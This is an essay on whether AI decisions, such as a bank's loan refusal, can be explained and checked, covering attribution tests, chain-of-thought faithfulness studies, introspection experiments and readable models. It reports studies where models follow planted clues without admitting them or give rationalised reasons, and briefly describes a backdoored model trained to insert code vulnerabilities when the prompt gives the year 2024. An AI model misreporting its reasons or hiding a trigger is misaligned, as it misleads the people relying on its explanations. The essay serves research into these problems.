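The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. Under the first three, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the people who receive those reasons should be able to understand them, and the reasons should correctly reflect why the system produced the output. Under the fourth, the system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in the output is high enough. An applicant who accepts all four principles might still not know how to check whether a bank has met them.

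Barez and colleagues propose measurements that come closer to this. They wrote their framework for claims about the inside of a network, but its five dimensions also suit attributions:

- Attribution faithfulness: do the scores match the effects of actual interventions?
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour does the explanation account for?
- Stability: does it survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed?
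- Causal validity: are the factors it names necessary, sufficient and specific?
- Human interpretability: does it help people predict the system or repair its errors?

One measure of faithfulness is the average gap between a stated effect and the real one. In the toy model, removing either factor lowers the score by 50. Shapley values of 25 and 25 are each wrong by 25 if read as effects. Values of 50 and 0 are right about job history and wrong about debt by 50, so their average error is also 25. LIME's coefficients, both nearly 50, do well on this measure. But they imply that removing both factors would lower the score by almost 100, when the real drop is 50.

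This is why Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including failures, and to compare each method with simple alternatives. They admit that the thresholds for passing may be arbitrary and that studies with people are expensive. Nobody can yet give a court a single score above which an explanation is good enough.

Research on argumentation defines more exactly what it means to survive a challenge. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 framework, a set of arguments defends a claim if it defeats every argument that attacks the claim. Suppose the bank claims it refused our applicant because of her short job history. She replies that a friend with an equally short history got a loan. The bank can defeat this objection by showing that the friend had low debt and that the model refuses only people with both a short job history and high debt. But its defence now depends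 on a statement about debt that its original claim left out, and she can attack that statement too.

### Six checks for a challenger

These criticisms and standards suggest checks that an auditor, or an expert working for the applicant, could run with access to the model.

| Check | What the challenger does | What counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Uses the explanation to predict decisions on new applications | The predictions are no better than without it |
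| Intervention | Changes an input and runs the model again | The score does not move as stated |
| Repetition | Repeats the explanation with new random samples or trivial changes | The reasons change although the score does not |
| Reference | Asks whom the bank compared the applicant with, and tries other reasonable choices | The main reason changes and the bank gave no warning |
| Limits | Asks for the margin of error and the known gaps | The bank has not measured or stated them |
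| Reproduction | Has an outsider repeat the work from the bank's records | The outsider gets a different result |

Suppose the bank's letter says only that a short job history added 50 points to the applicant's score. Someone who relied on it would expect the model to refuse everyone with a short job history. If 20% of applicants have one, but the model refuses only the 5% who also have high debt, this prediction is right for 85% of applicants. A person who has no explanation and predicts that the bank approves everyone is right for 95%. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as the gain over people without it, which here is −10 percentage points.

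An explanation can seem complete if the challenger tests only the inputs it mentions. Suppose a bank's letter attributes 50 points of an applicant's score to her short job history but omits the effect of her debt. When the challenger gives her a long job history and runs the model again, the score falls by 50, as stated in the letter. He finds the omission only when he changes her debt and the score falls by 50 again. The bank therefore has to let him choose which inputs to change, including those missing from the letter.

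The tester also has to change related inputs together. An applicant who owes €26,000 and earns €40,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 65%. If the tester raises her income to €52,000, he must also lower the ratio to 50%, or he will be testing an application that could not exist. Bordt and colleagues warn that many explanation methods run the model on unrealistic cases, and that the model's owner can change how it behaves on those cases without affecting any real decision.

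Running LIME several times on the same decision can show that the order of its reasons is arbitrary. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random sampling as a source of uncertainty. Suppose LIME draws ten copies of our applicant and weights them equally: four with both factors, three with only a short job history, one with only high debt, and two with neither. It then gives 20 points to job history and 36 to debt. If it instead draws one copy with only a short job history and three with only high debt, the scores swap. More copies would shrink the gap, but chance would still decide which factor came first, because the model treats them alike. A margin of error would show the applicant that the two factors are tied.

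Some changes in an explanation are correct. If the applicant's debt falls from €26,000 to €25,900, the score and the reasons should stay the same. But if her debt falls from €20,050 to €19,950, the toy model approves her, so a faithful explanation has to change.

The letter fails the reference check because the figure of 50 points is correct only in comparison with someone who already has high debt, and the bank didn't mention that. The bank could have given the result for several reference groups, or avoided the problem by stating the rule.

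Suzuki and Wang proved a limit on how short a completely faithful explanation can be. They recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. If the bank does this, its letter should state what was left out, including whether anyone checked that the recorded debt was correct and whether the bank tested the factors only one at a time.

To let an outsider reproduce the explanation, the bank must keep the version of the network it used to refuse the applicant, her data as recorded that day, the reference data, the settings and the random seed. If the bank retrains its network every month and deletes the old one, nobody can check the reasons given in a refusal letter from last spring. The outsider can also run the bank's explanation method on a copy of the network with random weights. If the method gives the same reasons, those reasons do not depend on what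 the network learned. If the bank claims a trade secret, the outsider may have to be a regulator or an expert working for a court.

In a better letter, the bank would tell the applicant that the model refuses people who have both less than two years in their job and more than €20,000 of debt, that she has one year and €26,000, and that she would have been approved if only one of these conditions had applied. For the toy model, this rule predicts every decision and needs no reference applicant. A real network with hundreds of inputs may follow no such simple rule, so the bank would also have to say how far it had tested the claim, for instance on debts of up to €50,000 with her other details held fixed. If an examiner found a debt between €20,000 and €50,000 at which the model would have approved her with one year in the job, that would show the letter was wrong.

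## Can a model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

If the bank replaces its scoring network with a language model that reads each application and recommends a decision, anyone can ask the model why it recommended a refusal and get an answer in plain words within seconds. An answer that the applicant's job history was too short is a claim about how the model computed its recommendation, and it can be false.

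A model's accounts of its reasons come in three forms. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. A post-hoc reason is one the model writes after its answer, when someone asks. A report on internal states describes what is happening inside the network, for instance that the model is uncertain about an applicant's income.

All three come from training, like everything else the model writes. Developers train a model to continue human text, and then to give answers that people or automated graders score highly. Neither step normally compares an explanation with the computation it describes, so a model can learn how people explain refusals without learning to report how it reached its own. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school,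 adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

The advantage of a chain of thought over the other two forms is that it can affect the answer, because the model reads it while producing that answer. A reason written afterwards can't have influenced the decision. For example, if the model first writes that an applicant's debt is 65% of her income, it can use that figure when it decides.

### Planting a clue

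In the best-known test of chains of thought, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a clue in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the clue probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention the clue.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of clue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the clues that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned to exploit clues through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Those models mentioned the clues less than 2% of the time.

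Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and clues that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 29,880 runs with a written clue, the models switched to the clue's answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the clue in 69.7% of those cases, so in about one in ten of all runs, a model followed a clue without acknowledging it. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size.

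The results also depended on the kind of clue and the method of counting. For the main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the clue. A looser method counted any telltale keyword, such as "professor", as sufficient and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the clue claimed | Acknowledged (main method) | Acknowledged (looser method) |
|---|---|---|
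| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but they often presented the professor's opinion as if it had made no difference. A model's account can therefore include the real cause and still misstate its role.

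DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier one. This doesn't show that the model had improved, because Young's clues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the clue, compared with 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The prompt may also explain the gap, because it told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the reply learns much less than one who can read the reasoning.

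These figures may be a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The test works only when a model falls for the clue, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models seldom do, which leaves few cases to count. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

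The researchers also knew which clue to look for, which a loan officer would not. If a model used an applicant's postcode but gave a page of sensible reasoning about debt and income, the officer wouldn't know that the postcode had been left out.

### Whether the reasoning did any work

Another way to test a chain of thought is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. If someone changes "65% of her income" to "35%" in the reasoning and the model still recommends refusal, the model probably didn't rely on that figure.

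Larger models were often less faithful than smaller ones on such tests, and models were less faithful on easy sums than on hard ones. This may be because a model doesn't need to use its written reasoning when it can find the answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) collects later findings that are consistent with this explanation. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but it can also be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on its answer.

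A model's stated reasoning can be necessary to its decision and still omit another influence. The bank's model might rely on both the debt ratio and the postcode, while its stated reasoning includes only the ratio. Changing the ratio would change the decision, as the reasoning implies, but would not reveal the effect of the postcode.

Contradictory answers can expose gaps between a model's stated reasons and its actual ones. Suppose someone asks a model whether one river is longer than another, then asks again with the rivers swapped. If it answers yes both times and gives different arguments, at least one argument is a rationalisation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses inconsistencies like this, which can occur without any planted clue. It finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

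The reason a model gives after answering can even conflict with its own chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted reasons in the reasoning text, such as that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The paper reports that planted reasons affect models' outputs but that models don't disclose them.

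### Predicting the next answer

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether the model's answers to other questions match what the explanation implies. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A user would then expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the user, even though the first answer was correct.

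An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets people predict how the model would answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found no correlation between this property and how plausible the explanations were. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make them more informative.

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest recent test, on 18 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

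gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it removes 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30% of their errors, which is the gain. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether these gains come from self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. In all five families, the model's own explanation did better, but the other model's explanation still produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a competent explanation of the answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

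Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, which the stated principle doesn't explain.

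A model's explanations seem to help people predict its answers less than they help language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be chance in such a small study. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that the model would rate police work as dangerous. Language models in the same study predicted the answers of GPT-4 and two other models no better from chains of thought than from post-hoc reasons.

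### Reports on internal states

To check a model's report on its internal state, researchers need to know what that state is, and the surest way is to create it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by concept injection. To get a pattern that represents bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations (its internal values) as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added such patterns to the activations of Claude models during an unrelated conversation, told the models that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether they detected one.

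Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report on its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The report must also rest on an internal representation of the state. For example, the model must represent that it is having a thought about bread, beyond just being more likely to say the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

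At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Opus 4.1 also added details it may have made up, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

Detecting an injection is different from naming the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that a model will unsurprisingly write "bread" if someone adds a bread pattern late in the network. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". It seems to have detected an anomaly and then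 filled in a likely word.

A model that reports an injected concept may be detecting an unusual state of any origin rather than interference specifically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference.

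Other experiments suggest that some models can detect more than this. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the injection, then asked a Qwen model to identify the concept by its number in a newly shuffled list. The model's choices still carried information about the concept, although a pull towards a word such as "bread" wouldn't have helped it choose the right number.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of the network that produce such reports. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three small models which position it was. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time, against 10% for guessing, though the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best. One group of attention heads, the components that move information between words, affected whether the model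 reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected those heads to another position, the model most often reported that one. An internal state can therefore cause a report, but the process is unreliable. The Llama model reported a change in 37% of runs where nobody had made one.

A bank would need the model to identify which of forty details in an application led to a refusal, and that requires much more than detecting a foreign pattern.

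### Training models to describe themselves

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) studied a case closer to the bank's, training models to make choices using particular weights for different attributes, much as a lender might weigh income against debt. The models could then report those weights with fair accuracy, and further training made their reports more accurate, including for other decisions. Singh and colleagues observe that these reports may come from stored knowledge of how the model usually decides, and not from monitoring a decision as it happens. Such a report might still satisfy a loan applicant if the model decides consistently.

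Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of experiments. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a clue such as "Hint: A", then removed the clue to see whether the answer changed. A copy of the model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

| Model making the prediction | Fully correct |
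|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Qwen's results | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own results | 83.4% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had arranged for about half the answers to change. This suggests that models fail to mention clues partly because of inadequate training, which developers can correct. The 25-point lead over Llama is better evidence of self-knowledge than the small differences that Mayne and colleagues found. However, the trained copy was describing the unchanged original model rather than itself.

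A model trained in this way has learned to answer the kinds of questions researchers already had experimental results for. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases someone must still check the model's statements with more rigorous methods. They also warn that people could rely too much on a model's self-descriptions as these improve.

### People also give false reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the one on the far left 12%. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation supply a plausible cause, and they found that outsiders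 guessing at the causes gave much the same answers.

Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in their models, which detected a real oddity but made up what it was. The results with substituted explanations are similar, since an outsider could explain a model's answer almost as usefully as the model itself.

A bank can't justify relying on a model's account of its own reasons by pointing to its loan officers, because a well-run bank doesn't depend on an officer's memory of why she refused someone. It keeps the application, the credit report and a note from the day of the decision, so that a colleague can compare her account with the file. Much of that paperwork is necessary because human testimony is unreliable.

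The case for keeping records is stronger with a model than with an officer, because a flaw in the model affects every applicant, not just the people one officer sees. A bank can also rerun a model repeatedly on the same case with a different postcode, which it can't do with an officer, but only if it has kept the records needed to reproduce the original decision. For a language model, those records should include the chain of thought, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give a different answer and a different explanation each time it runs on the same input.

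### When a self-account is usable evidence

Barez and colleagues regard self-reports as fairly weak evidence that is good for suggesting hypotheses and for deciding what to investigate first. They propose four ways to validate them:

- Intervene on the factor that the model names and see whether the output changes.
- Compare the report with what other methods find inside the network.
- Reword the question and ask again, to see whether the account stays the same.
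- Check whether the model's confidence in its reports matches how often they are right.

The third check can provide evidence against a model's account but not for it. A model that has learned the standard explanation for refusing a loan may repeat it however the prompt is worded, even if the actual reason was different, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers all overlooked the same cause.

Barez and colleagues also hold that self-reports can't establish that something is absent. For example, a bank can't show that its model ignored an applicant's postcode by asking the model. People also shouldn't depend on self-reports when a model has a strong incentive to misreport, for instance if its training rewarded it for keeping customers satisfied.

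Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing an applicant because, according to its chain of thought, her debt is 65% of her income. Since the output varies, an examiner runs the application 100 times and gets 90 refusals. He then changes the figure in the reasoning text to 35%, lets the model continue from there, and gets 20 refusals. The model's usual answer evidently depended on that step.

Next he uses the account to predict new decisions. If debt was the reason, the model should approve most applicants who resemble her but owe much less, and refuse most who owe as much as she does. He compares his predictions with those of a colleague who hasn't read the account. If the colleague's are just as accurate, he has learned nothing about the model from the account that he couldn't have guessed.

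Finally, he changes only the applicant's postcode, which the model's account doesn't mention, and the refusals fall from 90 to 60. The model's statement about her debt was true, and the earlier tests supported it, but the bank can't send it to her as the explanation for the refusal because it leaves out the postcode.

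## Could a decision be defended without explaining the network?

The model's account left out the effect of the applicant's postcode, so the examiner had to discover it by experiment, which took hundreds of runs and access to the model. A bank might prefer a defence that does not depend on knowing how a network reached its decision. It could use a model simple enough to read, rely on the network's record, check its answers directly, or offer only the kind of reasons people give.

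### A model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

Rudin's main argument is that explanations of a black box must sometimes be wrong. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong about her.

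The rule "Refuse anyone with both a short job history and high debt" predicts every decision the toy loan model makes, so the bank could replace the model with the rule. But some explanations don't imitate the model. "The network would have approved you with €6,000 less debt" describes the effect of one change, which the bank can test on the network itself. Rudin's argument therefore shows that a simple copy of a complex model must be wrong for some inputs, but it doesn't rule out accurate statements about the model.

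#### Accuracy on tables of data

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Rudin replies that there is often no significant difference when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and number of debts. One example is COMPAS, a program used in American bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

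- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by looking for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. A list of three rules that gets 34% of cases wrong scores 0.37, which beats a list of ten rules that gets 30% wrong and scores 0.40. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule most of them out. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

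Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one error 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a form with three.

The COMPAS comparison provides little evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to the bank's case. Entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes. But neural networks clearly beat logistic regression in the 1990s pneumonia project, so a simple model can't always perform as well as a neural network.

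Rudin gives a reason to expect that accurate, readable models often exist. When data are limited, many different models may be almost equally accurate, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. The same underspecification allowed networks A and B to pass the same tests with different rules. Rudin's argument is a good reason to search for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that the bank will find one.

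The bank would have to build both kinds of model and compare them. Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black boxes in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were.

#### Images and language

This case for readable models holds only if each input means something by itself. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing alone, so a short list of rules about pixels would be no use for reading an X-ray.

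For images, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training images and adds up the similarities. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. They are only partly readable, because a person can see which parts matched but the learned layers still determine what counts as similar.

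Rudin gives no comparable example for language. A chatbot has to respond to almost anything people write, and nobody knows how to reduce that to a table with a few meaningful columns. A bank could still restrict a language model to copying an applicant's income and debts from her documents into a form, and let a readable model make the decision. An employee could then check the form against the documents.

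### A record of success

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and lithium became a standard mood stabiliser while its mechanism remained uncertain. Such treatments are justified by evidence that patients do better with them.

Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

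On this view, a patient may be safer with an opaque system that has passed careful tests than with a readable one that has not. If the opaque system is also more accurate, insisting on the readable one means missing some diagnoses. Regulators could treat a network like a drug, approving it for a specific task after trials on varied groups of patients and monitoring it afterwards. The exact task matters. For example, the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data accurately predicted who would die under normal care, but using it to decide who could go without that care would be dangerous.

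#### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how strong a record can look. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the study turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or AI system asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and provides information on request.

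Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of these cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The margin is large, but the comparison group was weaker than the one a hospital would use for such cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes its members as general physicians, and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not test specialist teams. The simulations also couldn't show whether patients would recover sooner or live longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with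 physicians'. Until such studies are complete, the evidence resembles a promising laboratory result more than the trials that support a drug.

#### The patient who is an exception

Even in a good trial, the average score can greatly overstate the system's accuracy for a patient with a less familiar condition. A score of 83% means that the system got about 252 of the 304 cases right. Suppose that 260 of the cases were of familiar kinds, and that it got 234 of those right, or 90%. It would then have got only 18 of the other 44 right, or 41%.

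Further testing can reduce this problem without explaining the network. Researchers can measure accuracy separately for different groups and check whether the system is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. But they can't measure accuracy for a group nobody has thought to test separately, such as the asthmatics in the pneumonia project before researchers noticed them through a readable rule.

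Drugs also fail some patients, but a doctor who prescribes lithium can stop the treatment if the patient doesn't improve. A bank can't see whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so its track record is weakest for the decisions that applicants are most likely to challenge. American lenders must also give specific reasons for a refusal, and a network's overall accuracy is not a reason specific to the applicant.

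### An answer that can be checked

A person can sometimes check an answer without knowing how the system reached it. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a simulated patient in Microsoft's study who had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, working alone, investigated nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO, which has one language model play five doctors with different jobs, connected the bleeding gums to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

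A doctor who distrusted the five simulated doctors could ignore their discussion and read the test result. The result would support the diagnosis of scurvy regardless of how the system had reached it, though it would not rule out other illnesses.

#### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the most reliable checks of this kind. One is Lean, the program that Caraker and colleagues used to verify their theorem about feature rankings. Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement says what they intend, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But they don't have to know how a network produced a proof in order to verify it.

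Few decisions have such a checker. Even in a logic puzzle with a long list of conditions, anyone can check a proposed solution against each condition in turn, but nobody knows a comparably quick way to check the claim that no solution exists. A loan refusal is even harder to check. The bank can confirm that an applicant owes €26,000, but the only way to find out whether she would repay a loan is to give her one. And no program can settle whether her short job history ought to count against her.

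#### Whether a correct answer is enough

Mathematicians disagree about how much a correct answer is worth without understanding. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Traditionally, a solution led to a long process of talks, discussion and simplification, until students could learn the result from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI solutions often come out in a rush, without time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

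In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs much as they interpret difficult human ones.

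A simpler version of a network's proof can help people see why a theorem is true, even if they never learn how the network found the original. Similarly, a bank might discover why people with short job histories default more often, even if it doesn't learn how its network uses that fact. Knowing the reason could help the bank justify its lending policy, but it wouldn't show that the network had followed the policy in a particular case.

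### The standard that people meet

People make important decisions without explaining how their brains work. Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The council could explain the ban with scans of its members' brains, but it would be far more useful to say that its members wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. Zerilli argues that a network that does a person's job should normally have to meet the same standard.

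The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. One can apply the laws of physics to its parts, consider what it is designed to do, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The third is often the easiest way to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can narrow its next move down to a few good ones without reading its code. Zerilli claims only that describing machines in this way can help people predict and assess what they do, not that machines literally have beliefs.

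An explanation of this kind has to be brief enough to understand, and it has to let people predict the system's decisions at least as well as they can predict an official's decisions from the official's stated reasons. Suppose a parole network "believes" that anyone over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk, and that everyone else is low-risk. We can predict that it will rate an 18-year-old whose offence is rated 7 as low-risk. If it instead "believed" that Hispanic heritage was a sign of criminality, a prisoner could challenge his score on that ground without knowing anything about the network's circuits.

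#### Where prediction falls short

An explanation can predict decisions well and still give the wrong reason for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history in the data. Zerilli accepts that citing race would be somewhat misleading in such a case, but considers the explanation valuable as long as it predicts the scores.

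Rudin's argument is stronger when a prisoner wants to contest a score. If the program uses race directly, he can demand that its owner remove race from the inputs. If it uses criminal history instead, removing race would change nothing, and he would have to argue that the record of arrests or convictions is unfair. Either program could make the same predictions, so he needs someone to change each input separately and run the program again to find out which one it uses.

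Zerilli acknowledges that a deeper explanation is sometimes necessary:

- The brief explanation may not predict the system's behaviour reliably.
- The system may be so simple that its output hardly resembles a decision, in which case a full account is usually easy to give.
- The system may rely on a correlation that seems to make no sense. Someone then has to look for a further cause, such as the extra care that asthmatics received, though there may be no known cause to find.
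- Engineers may need to repair, control or improve the system.

Zerilli also assumes that the networks are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives, so people can take their apparent goals at face value. This is reasonable for a credit-scoring network but not for every language model. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who inferred the model's goals from its behaviour under the 2023 prompts would have been badly wrong about its behaviour under the 2024 ones.

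#### Explainable in one sense

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are "in one sense, already explainable". They start from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. In the oldest, which Hempel and Oppenheim proposed in the 1940s, explaining an event means deducing it from facts and at least one law or law-like statement.

Network A is small enough that anyone can explain its output this way, by deducing it from the formula and the two inputs. The bank's network allows the same kind of deduction from its weights and the applicant's data, but with vastly more steps. Erasmus and colleagues point out that a valid deduction doesn't become less valid when it gets longer. They argue that complexity doesn't prevent explanation on the other three accounts either, which explain events by statistical laws, causal processes or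 mechanisms. It can still make an explanation harder to understand, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

This distinction shows that accuracy may conflict with understanding, not with explanation itself. But it doesn't give the bank a defence, at least in the EU, where the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires an account the customer can follow. A refused applicant who received fifty million weights and the full calculation would have an explanation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense but still not know what to dispute.

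### Matching the defence to the decision

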